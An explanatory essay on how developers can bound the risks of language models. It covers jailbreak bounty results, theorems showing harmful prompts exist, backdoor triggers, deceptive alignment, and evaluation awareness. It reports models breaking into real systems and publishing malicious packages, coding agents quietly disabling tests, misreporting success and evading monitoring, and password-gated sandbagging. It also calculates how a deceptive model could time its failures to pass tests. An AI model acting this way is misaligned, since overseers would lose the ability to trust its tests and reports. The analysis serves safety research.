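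The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens as the number of requests grows. Such a forecast can show that a million careless attempts will probably produce a failure, but an attacker who learns from each attempt may need far fewer.

### The attacker-bounded claim

A claim that covers adaptive attackers has to specify which attackers it covers. Let 𝒜 be the set of all attackers with a given access, knowledge and budget. The attacker-bounded claim is

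Pr[ attacker a succeeds ] ≤ q, for every a in 𝒜

Cryptographers define security in much the same way, over all attackers with limited computation. The average-case claim is the special case in which the attacker can only draw one input at random from D. If the attacker can try every input and q is zero, the attacker-bounded claim becomes the worst-case claim.

Each part of the claim can change the result:

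- Access covers what the attacker can send and see, and whether they can download the weights. Someone with the weights can retrain the model or run it without the company's filters.
- Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in security of assuming that they know its design.
- Budget can be hours, money, computing power, queries or accounts.
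- Success needs a threshold. An attack may get past a filter but leave the model much less useful.

Disguising requests and answers can make a model worse at its task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

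### What red-team hours support

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test them, it pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants used one strategy to try to get detailed answers to eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

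| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check of request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Same, with a first check of the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is the strongest. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

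Hours measure an attacker's effort better than attempts do. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant average rate per hour, the 3/n rule puts that rate at no more than about one every 580 hours, with 95% confidence. An attacker with 40 hours would then have at most about a 7% chance of finding one, and an attacker with 580 hours at most about 63%. The test therefore supports a useful claim about an attacker who spends a week on the problem, but only a weak one about an attacker who spends several months.

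This calculation treats every hour as equal, but 100 people who each work for 17 hours may never get as far as one person who works for 1,700. Skill also matters. The bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A claim based on the bounty alone would have been wrong for those experts.

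The number of hours spent searching can be uncertain. For an earlier bounty, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' reports, so it may be too high, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it was.

Shah and colleagues suggest giving red teams extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two don't share blind spots. They add that more research is needed on how to estimate overall risk from the difficulty of a jailbreak.

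### From effort to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical assistant and novice attackers with less than $30,000. Red-teamers record how long they need to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer uses these times to estimate how many novices would give up.

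Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 requests and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards for all 300 requests adds 60 days, the total rises to 90. Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, half would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds. With the safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 a year to 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The developer subtracts the attacks that would succeed without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds.

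The estimate can become outdated when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the red team keeps working after release and monitors social media and black markets. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly fail, and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit. A developer who can respond within one month would have enough time.

These results depend on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach is hard to justify for attacks that need only a few requests, and does not settle how to handle harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond.

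### Why a worst-case claim is out of reach

A single universal jailbreak disproves the claim that no prompt can produce a harmful answer, and the UK AI Security Institute found one in every system it tested. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such prompts must exist.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋:

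P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model receives a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. α is greater than zero, however small.
2. The two parts remain different enough that each additional sentence typical of the ill-behaved part provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that the text came from that part.
3. The ill-behaved part behaves badly after any prompt. On a scale from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), its average score is never above some negative number γ.

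A prompt changes the weights in the same way as evidence changes a belief. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies that part's weight relative to the other by about e^β, so its influence grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. For any ε > 0, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

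Suppose α is e^−20, or about two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5 ≈ 4.7, so a prompt of five sentences is enough. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. If a developer draws 100 answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs about one more sentence.

In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues trained a second version to express disagreeable attitudes and used it to write prompts. A few sentences of these prompts made the original model adopt similar attitudes. The trained version was only a stand-in for P₋, which nobody can extract from a model. A disagreeable attitude is also much easier to produce than correct instructions for a weapon.

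The theorem does not cover every safeguard. It would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, because α would then be zero. Giving a harmful sentence a tiny probability is also not enough to meet the third assumption, which requires a whole part of the model that behaves badly after any prompt. The result concerns only the next sentence, but dangerous help usually takes many sentences. It also applies to a model with fixed weights, and a separate classifier could still block the answer. Wolf and colleagues mention that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory.

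*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its theorem, an attacker who can make limited changes to a request will probably find a jailbreak unless the model's possible answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region.

An attacker-bounded claim can be true even if both theorems apply, because a person with 40 hours to search may not find a harmful prompt that exists. For a language model protected by filters, it is therefore more realistic to bound how often specified attackers succeed than to prove that no harmful prompt exists.

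### The attacker who already has the trigger

A limit based on red-team effort depends on the attacker starting with no more relevant knowledge than the red team. Someone who planted a backdoor knows its trigger, and the red team doesn't. If the trigger is a random sequence of five tokens, 198,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each have a total chance of about 6 in 10^16 of containing it, however the testers write them, while the attacker needs only one prompt. Giving the red team more time or money would hardly change this, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't give it to the testers.

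The risk from an attacker therefore has two parts:

Pr[success] ≤ Pr[attacker has a working trigger] + Pr[success without one]

If red-teaming supports a limit of 1% on the second part and other evidence supports a limit of 0.1% on the first, the total is at most 1.1%. Without evidence about the first part, the total could be as high as 100%, even if the red team never succeeded. Even an expert who could read the whole model would fail to find a trigger that works like a digital signature.

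Clymer and colleagues need this missing evidence to argue that the assistant will behave in use as it did in testing. They dismiss data poisoning on the grounds that nobody who might poison the model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. This argument about motive may be reasonable for that threat, but it would be much weaker for theft or sabotage, where the person who plants the backdoor could profit from using it or selling the trigger.

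A developer can better support the first limit with a provenance claim, which specifies who could have altered the training data or the weights and what would have prevented or revealed a change. The list of people who could have altered the weights can be short. The developer can restrict and record access to the weights, and can compute a cryptographic hash of them when training ends and use it to check that the released file is identical.

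Outsiders may want more than the developer's word. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The methods they discussed included:

- recomputation, in which a checker repeats part of a calculation and compares the results;
- zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing private data such as the weights;
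- confidential computing, in which special hardware protects a program while it runs and can certify which program it was.

All three can help show that the recorded training produced the released model, but not that the training data were clean. Even if the developer is honest and the training run is fully verified, the model would still learn from a poisoned web page in the data.

Almost anyone could have altered public web text, so for this data a developer has to base its argument on what poisoning could achieve. The experiments on planted backdoors only partly support such an argument, because a few hundred documents were enough to plant one kind of backdoor but not another. The developer has much more control over the smaller datasets used later in training, and can record who wrote and reviewed each example.

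### Where averages still help

Many people who ask a model for something harmful may try once or twice and give up. If 100,000 people a month each make one crude request for help with a scam, and the safeguards fail on 0.5% of these requests, about 500 people get help. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% cuts that to 100. For harms that add up in this way, the average number of failures is the right measure, and a developer can estimate it from a sample of real requests. If one success could kill thousands of people, the chance that anyone succeeds matters more than the average.

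Averages also measure how safeguards affect ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their last system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The filter had no visible effect, so few users were likely to be adapting to it, and the figure is a good estimate of how often such a system would refuse people in normal use.

The failure rate for casual misuse can change quickly, however. Once an expert publishes a working jailbreak, people who could not have found it themselves can copy it into their own requests. A rate measured the week before no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

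## Misaligned models: when the model chooses the moment

If a misaligned model can detect which inputs offer a real opportunity to pursue its own aims, it can misbehave on those and behave well on all the others. It does not depend on a person to find a rare input and send it.

Suppose a company trains an agent to look after its servers, and during training the agent acquires the unintended aim of copying its weights to an outside computer. Each time it tries this, the training process adjusts the weights to make another attempt less likely. An agent that understood this could protect its aim by doing its job properly while it believed it was in training, which is called deceptive alignment. Training would then have nothing to correct, and the aim would survive until the company released the agent.

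### The analogy with backdoors

ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, with these counterparts:

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The attacker | Ordinary training |
| The original model | A model that stays aligned outside training |
| The backdoored model | The deceptively aligned model |
| The trigger | A clue that the model has left training |

In both cases, two models behave almost identically on typical inputs and very differently on a few others. A tester who samples typical inputs can't tell the deceptive server agent from one that does its job.

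Unlike a backdoor, misaligned behaviour is not planted by anyone, so a developer could account for every training document and every change to the weights and still not have ruled it out. A provenance claim therefore offers no protection here, though it offers some against backdoors. On the other hand, nobody chose the trigger to defeat a scanner, and the developer has a record of the training that produced the model.

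Nobody holds a key to the behaviour either, so no thief can use it on demand or sell it. It becomes dangerous only when the right circumstances arise or the model creates them, as the server agent might by switching off a log.

The trigger is also different. A backdoor responds to an input feature that someone fixed in advance, whereas the server agent would act on a conclusion that it is in real use and that an attempt would succeed. It could reach that conclusion from thousands of combinations of clues, and might stop reaching it after reading a news article about a new kind of test. A scanner that looks for a memorized string would therefore not detect this trigger.

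This also weakens the defence that Christiano and colleagues proved for their detection game, which works when the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. ARC argues that deceptive alignment would probably meet that condition, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would remove the behaviour. But the defence trains new models on the suspect model's ordinary answers and relies on the trigger being random. A deceptive model's trigger depends on careful reasoning, and a new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC also doubts that favouring simpler or more regular models would help, because strategies based on pursuing goals may be more general than the alternatives.

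### Low stakes and high stakes

A rare failure matters more when a single decision can do more damage. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Suppose an agent sorts support tickets, makes 10,000 decisions a day and can lose the company at most $5 with each. If the company needs a week to notice a new kind of mistake and retrain the agent, the mistake costs at most $350,000. Because the agent learns from the inputs it receives, nobody has to foresee the difficult ones, and good average performance is enough.

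This argument assumes that retraining works. If a single decision can corrupt the training data or give the agent control of the machines it runs on, the setting is no longer low-stakes, and a deceptively aligned model would look for such a decision.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one in which a model is measured on its average performance and must also avoid catastrophic failures entirely while in use.

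Developers cannot expect a model never to make mistakes. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the detection game, therefore proposed a narrower requirement, which Evan Hubinger adopts in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The model should perform well on average and always behave acceptably, which allows for honest mistakes. The server agent may crash a machine because it misread an instruction, but it must never try to smuggle out its weights. The worst-case claim then has to rule out only competent pursuit of the wrong aim, which a model can avoid by not trying.

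### Describing an input that nobody can write

Adversarial training can enforce this requirement only on inputs that testers can produce. Hubinger cites Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. As with the earlier cryptographic puzzle, testers can describe such an input but cannot produce it.

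Relaxed adversarial training, another of Christiano's ideas, asks the tester only to describe the input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. If α is the description, its score is

Pr[α is true of an input in use] × Pr[the model behaves unacceptably, if α is true]

A description's score is the probability that an input will fit it, multiplied by the probability that the model will behave unacceptably on such an input. The total probability of unacceptable behaviour is at least as high as this score. If one input in a billion will fit the description and the model is certain to behave unacceptably on it, the score is one in a billion, even though no tester has seen such an input. An adversary, itself an AI system, searches for the description with the highest score, and training then lowers that score.

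Both probabilities are hard to estimate. The first requires a good forecast of what the model will encounter in use. Testers cannot measure the second by sampling, because they would need the factors to create a sample. They would have to estimate it from the model's internals, using tools that a deceptive model might be able to mislead. Hubinger also wants a stronger version of the model to do the checking, which raises the problem of a misaligned model overseeing itself. Developers could instead use an earlier version that they already trust.

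The Alignment Research Center expects its methods for estimating rare failures to be one way of carrying out this plan.

### An early test of adversarial training

Ziegler and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model added one sentence to a short story, and a small classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers counted any injury it missed as a catastrophe.

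Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on excerpts from fan fiction and then collected inputs that fooled it. Contractors wrote some by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. For others, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score. The researchers then trained new classifiers on these failures and measured how long contractors needed to find another one. The table gives average times, with 95% intervals in brackets.

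| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Random sampling showed no such difference. Among 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifiers from before and after adversarial training each missed two. With so few misses, the true miss rate among excerpts with an injury could be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Sampling also found failures slowly. At one miss per 50,000 excerpts, someone who read an excerpt every ten seconds would need about 139 hours to find one, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes on the original classifier.

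Doubling the search time is a modest gain when even one failure is unacceptable. Many of the contractors' examples were borderline, but when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found clearer examples of injuries that got through.

The experiment is also a limited guide to deceptive alignment. Ziegler and colleagues think many of the failures came from the classifier's limited ability. A model that misunderstands a sentence can miss an injury by accident. Greater capability would reduce such mistakes, but it would also make a deceptive model better at choosing when to misbehave.

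### Would a deceptive model give itself away?

A deceptive model has to judge whether a situation is real and will sometimes be wrong. The Alignment Research Center's proposal for estimating rare failures relies on these mistakes.

How often these failures happen in tests depends on the model's caution and the realism of the tests. Suppose the model combines all its clues that an opportunity is real into one score. The score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in tests and 4 in real opportunities. If the model acts only when the score exceeds 6, it acts in one in 44 real opportunities but only about one in a billion tests, so a million tests would almost certainly find no failures.

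Suppose more realistic tests raise the average score in tests to 3. If the model keeps its threshold at 6, it will act in about one test in 740, and a few thousand tests will probably expose it. If it raises the threshold to 9 to keep the risk of exposure at one in a billion, it will act in only one real opportunity in 3.5 million. Realistic tests can therefore reduce the danger even if the model never fails one. They don't help against a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, which no test could contain.

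Some misaligned behaviour is common enough for average-case measurement to detect. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2% of them. In some sessions, an agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. By the 3/n rule, a sample of about 150 sessions would probably include at least one case of behaviour this common. Average-case measurement provides much less evidence about a model that would behave well in all 8,600 sessions because none of them offered it enough to gain.

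A model could also do without a trigger and misbehave at random, at the constant low rate that the Alignment Research Center warns about. Hubinger works out the odds. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n independent tests, and that every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in m uses is then

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tests, the probability of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses and 99.9% over the next billion. The 99.9% figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero.

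A deceptive model could choose its rate to suit the numbers. If it behaves well with probability p each time and a single failure in testing would expose it, its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use is

p^n × (1 − p^m)

This chance is highest when p^m = n/(n + m). With a million tests and a billion uses, the model's best failure rate is about seven per billion, and its plan works 99% of the time. With a million tests and only a thousand uses, the plan works about once in 2,700 tries. A developer can therefore keep this risk low by limiting how often a model acts before the next round of testing.

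The calculation holds only if the model cannot distinguish tests from real use, because otherwise it would do better to wait for real use before misbehaving. Hubinger adds that even a model that cannot tell them apart may misbehave on the inputs that matter most to it. If those are also the inputs where failure does the most harm, the failure rate will understate the danger.

Researchers built the sleeper models used in experiments on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training did not reliably remove planted backdoors, but it did not show how often ordinary training would produce anything similar. Models with planted aims are still useful for testing auditors. If auditors cannot find an aim that a colleague planted, they have little reason to trust a clean result on a released model. If they do find it, that is weaker evidence that their methods would work on a released model, because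 an aim that arose from ordinary training might look different.

### Can models tell tests from reality?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models often notice tests, but that their judgement can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's models broke into real systems during security exercises. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

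One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context. Anthropic also reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying its actions.

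This is close to the reverse of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 did harm while describing its surroundings as a test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide the evidence. But the incident shows that a model's statements about whether it is in a test can be a poor guide to how it will act. In July, Anthropic relied on such statements when it said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation, a claim it now considers too strong.

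The incidents also show that an overall failure rate may reveal little. Anthropic searched a deliberately wide collection of about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents took place over seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

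Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the recreated scenario. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but only better training would make the models safer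 in real use.

A tester can try to separate the two explanations by telling a model that it is being tested. The blogger peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts models to cheat and adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognizes could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

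In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

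### Inability arguments

An inability argument is that a model could not carry out the catastrophe even if it tried, so what it would choose to do doesn't matter. If a model lacks the skill to break into a well-defended data centre, no trigger can make it do so, even one that is very rare or that no tester could write. For this particular harm, the worst-case claim C(M(x)) = 0 is then true for every input x, and nobody has to sample the inputs.

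An input can supply some of the skill the model lacks. For example, a long prompt might contain a complete plan for the break-in. The argument therefore has to cover the model together with any tools and help it might receive.

Testers can support an inability argument with tasks that are easier than the catastrophe. If a model fails at these with good tools and many attempts, it would probably fail at the harder task too. Such tests are more informative than watching whether the model behaves well, because training improves the parts of a model that affect its training scores. A model that can plan a break-in has therefore probably used related skills to earn higher scores, and tests can measure those skills.

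The argument is weaker if a model can fail on purpose. One of the models in the activation-matching experiments did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, so an ordinary test would have underestimated its ability. Testers who are allowed to retrain the model can train it on a few examples of a task and see whether its score jumps. A large jump from so little training would suggest that the model already had the skill.

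Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument of this kind. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It considers them very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that is still unknown. For misalignment that depends on context, the kind that resembles a backdoor, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that its models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly with scale.

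METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

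Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions.

An inability argument stops holding as capabilities grow, because it covers only the models and tools testers have examined. The next model may be able to do what the last one could not, even if the two behave identically in every alignment test. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

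The same commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research and development have saturated, meaning that the models now score about as high as the tests can measure. Saturated tests show the least a model can do but not the limit of its ability, so they can't support an inability argument.

A model can also cross a warning threshold before anyone is sure that it has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

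### Claims that fit a misaligned model

For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe deliberately, it must be able to do so, it must try, and nothing must stop it:

Pr[catastrophe] = Pr[able] × Pr[tries, if able] × Pr[nothing stops it, if it is able and tries]

If separate evidence limits the three factors to 5%, 10% and 20%, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1%. If the next model is certainly able to cause one, the same limits on the other two factors give at most 2%, twenty times as high. Those two limits may also have to rise, since a more capable model may be better at recognizing tests and getting past safeguards.

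An inability claim limits the first factor. To support the claim, the developer needs tests that the model cannot yet pass, attempts to draw out hidden skills by retraining, and a margin between the tested tasks and the catastrophe. The developer must repeat this work for each new model and each important new tool.

The probability that the model tries is the hardest to limit. An average-case claim based on tests is enough only if the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test. To support that, a developer has to measure how hints about testing change the model's behaviour and compare the results with samples from real use. If no test can contain the trigger, the evidence has to come from inside the model, perhaps from an estimate of rare failures or from tools that can identify its aims. The developer would need to check those methods on models in which someone else had planted hidden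 aims.

The claim that safeguards will stop a model from taking harmful actions is an attacker-bounded claim in which the model is the attacker. A red team can test it by taking the model's place and trying to get harmful actions past the safeguards with the same access and resources. This test works whether or not the model is deceptive, but only if the red team is at least as skilled as the model, which gets harder to ensure as models improve.

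Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents in its September assessment. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Evidence that monitors will stop a misaligned model therefore needs to include tests in which the model's account of events is false.
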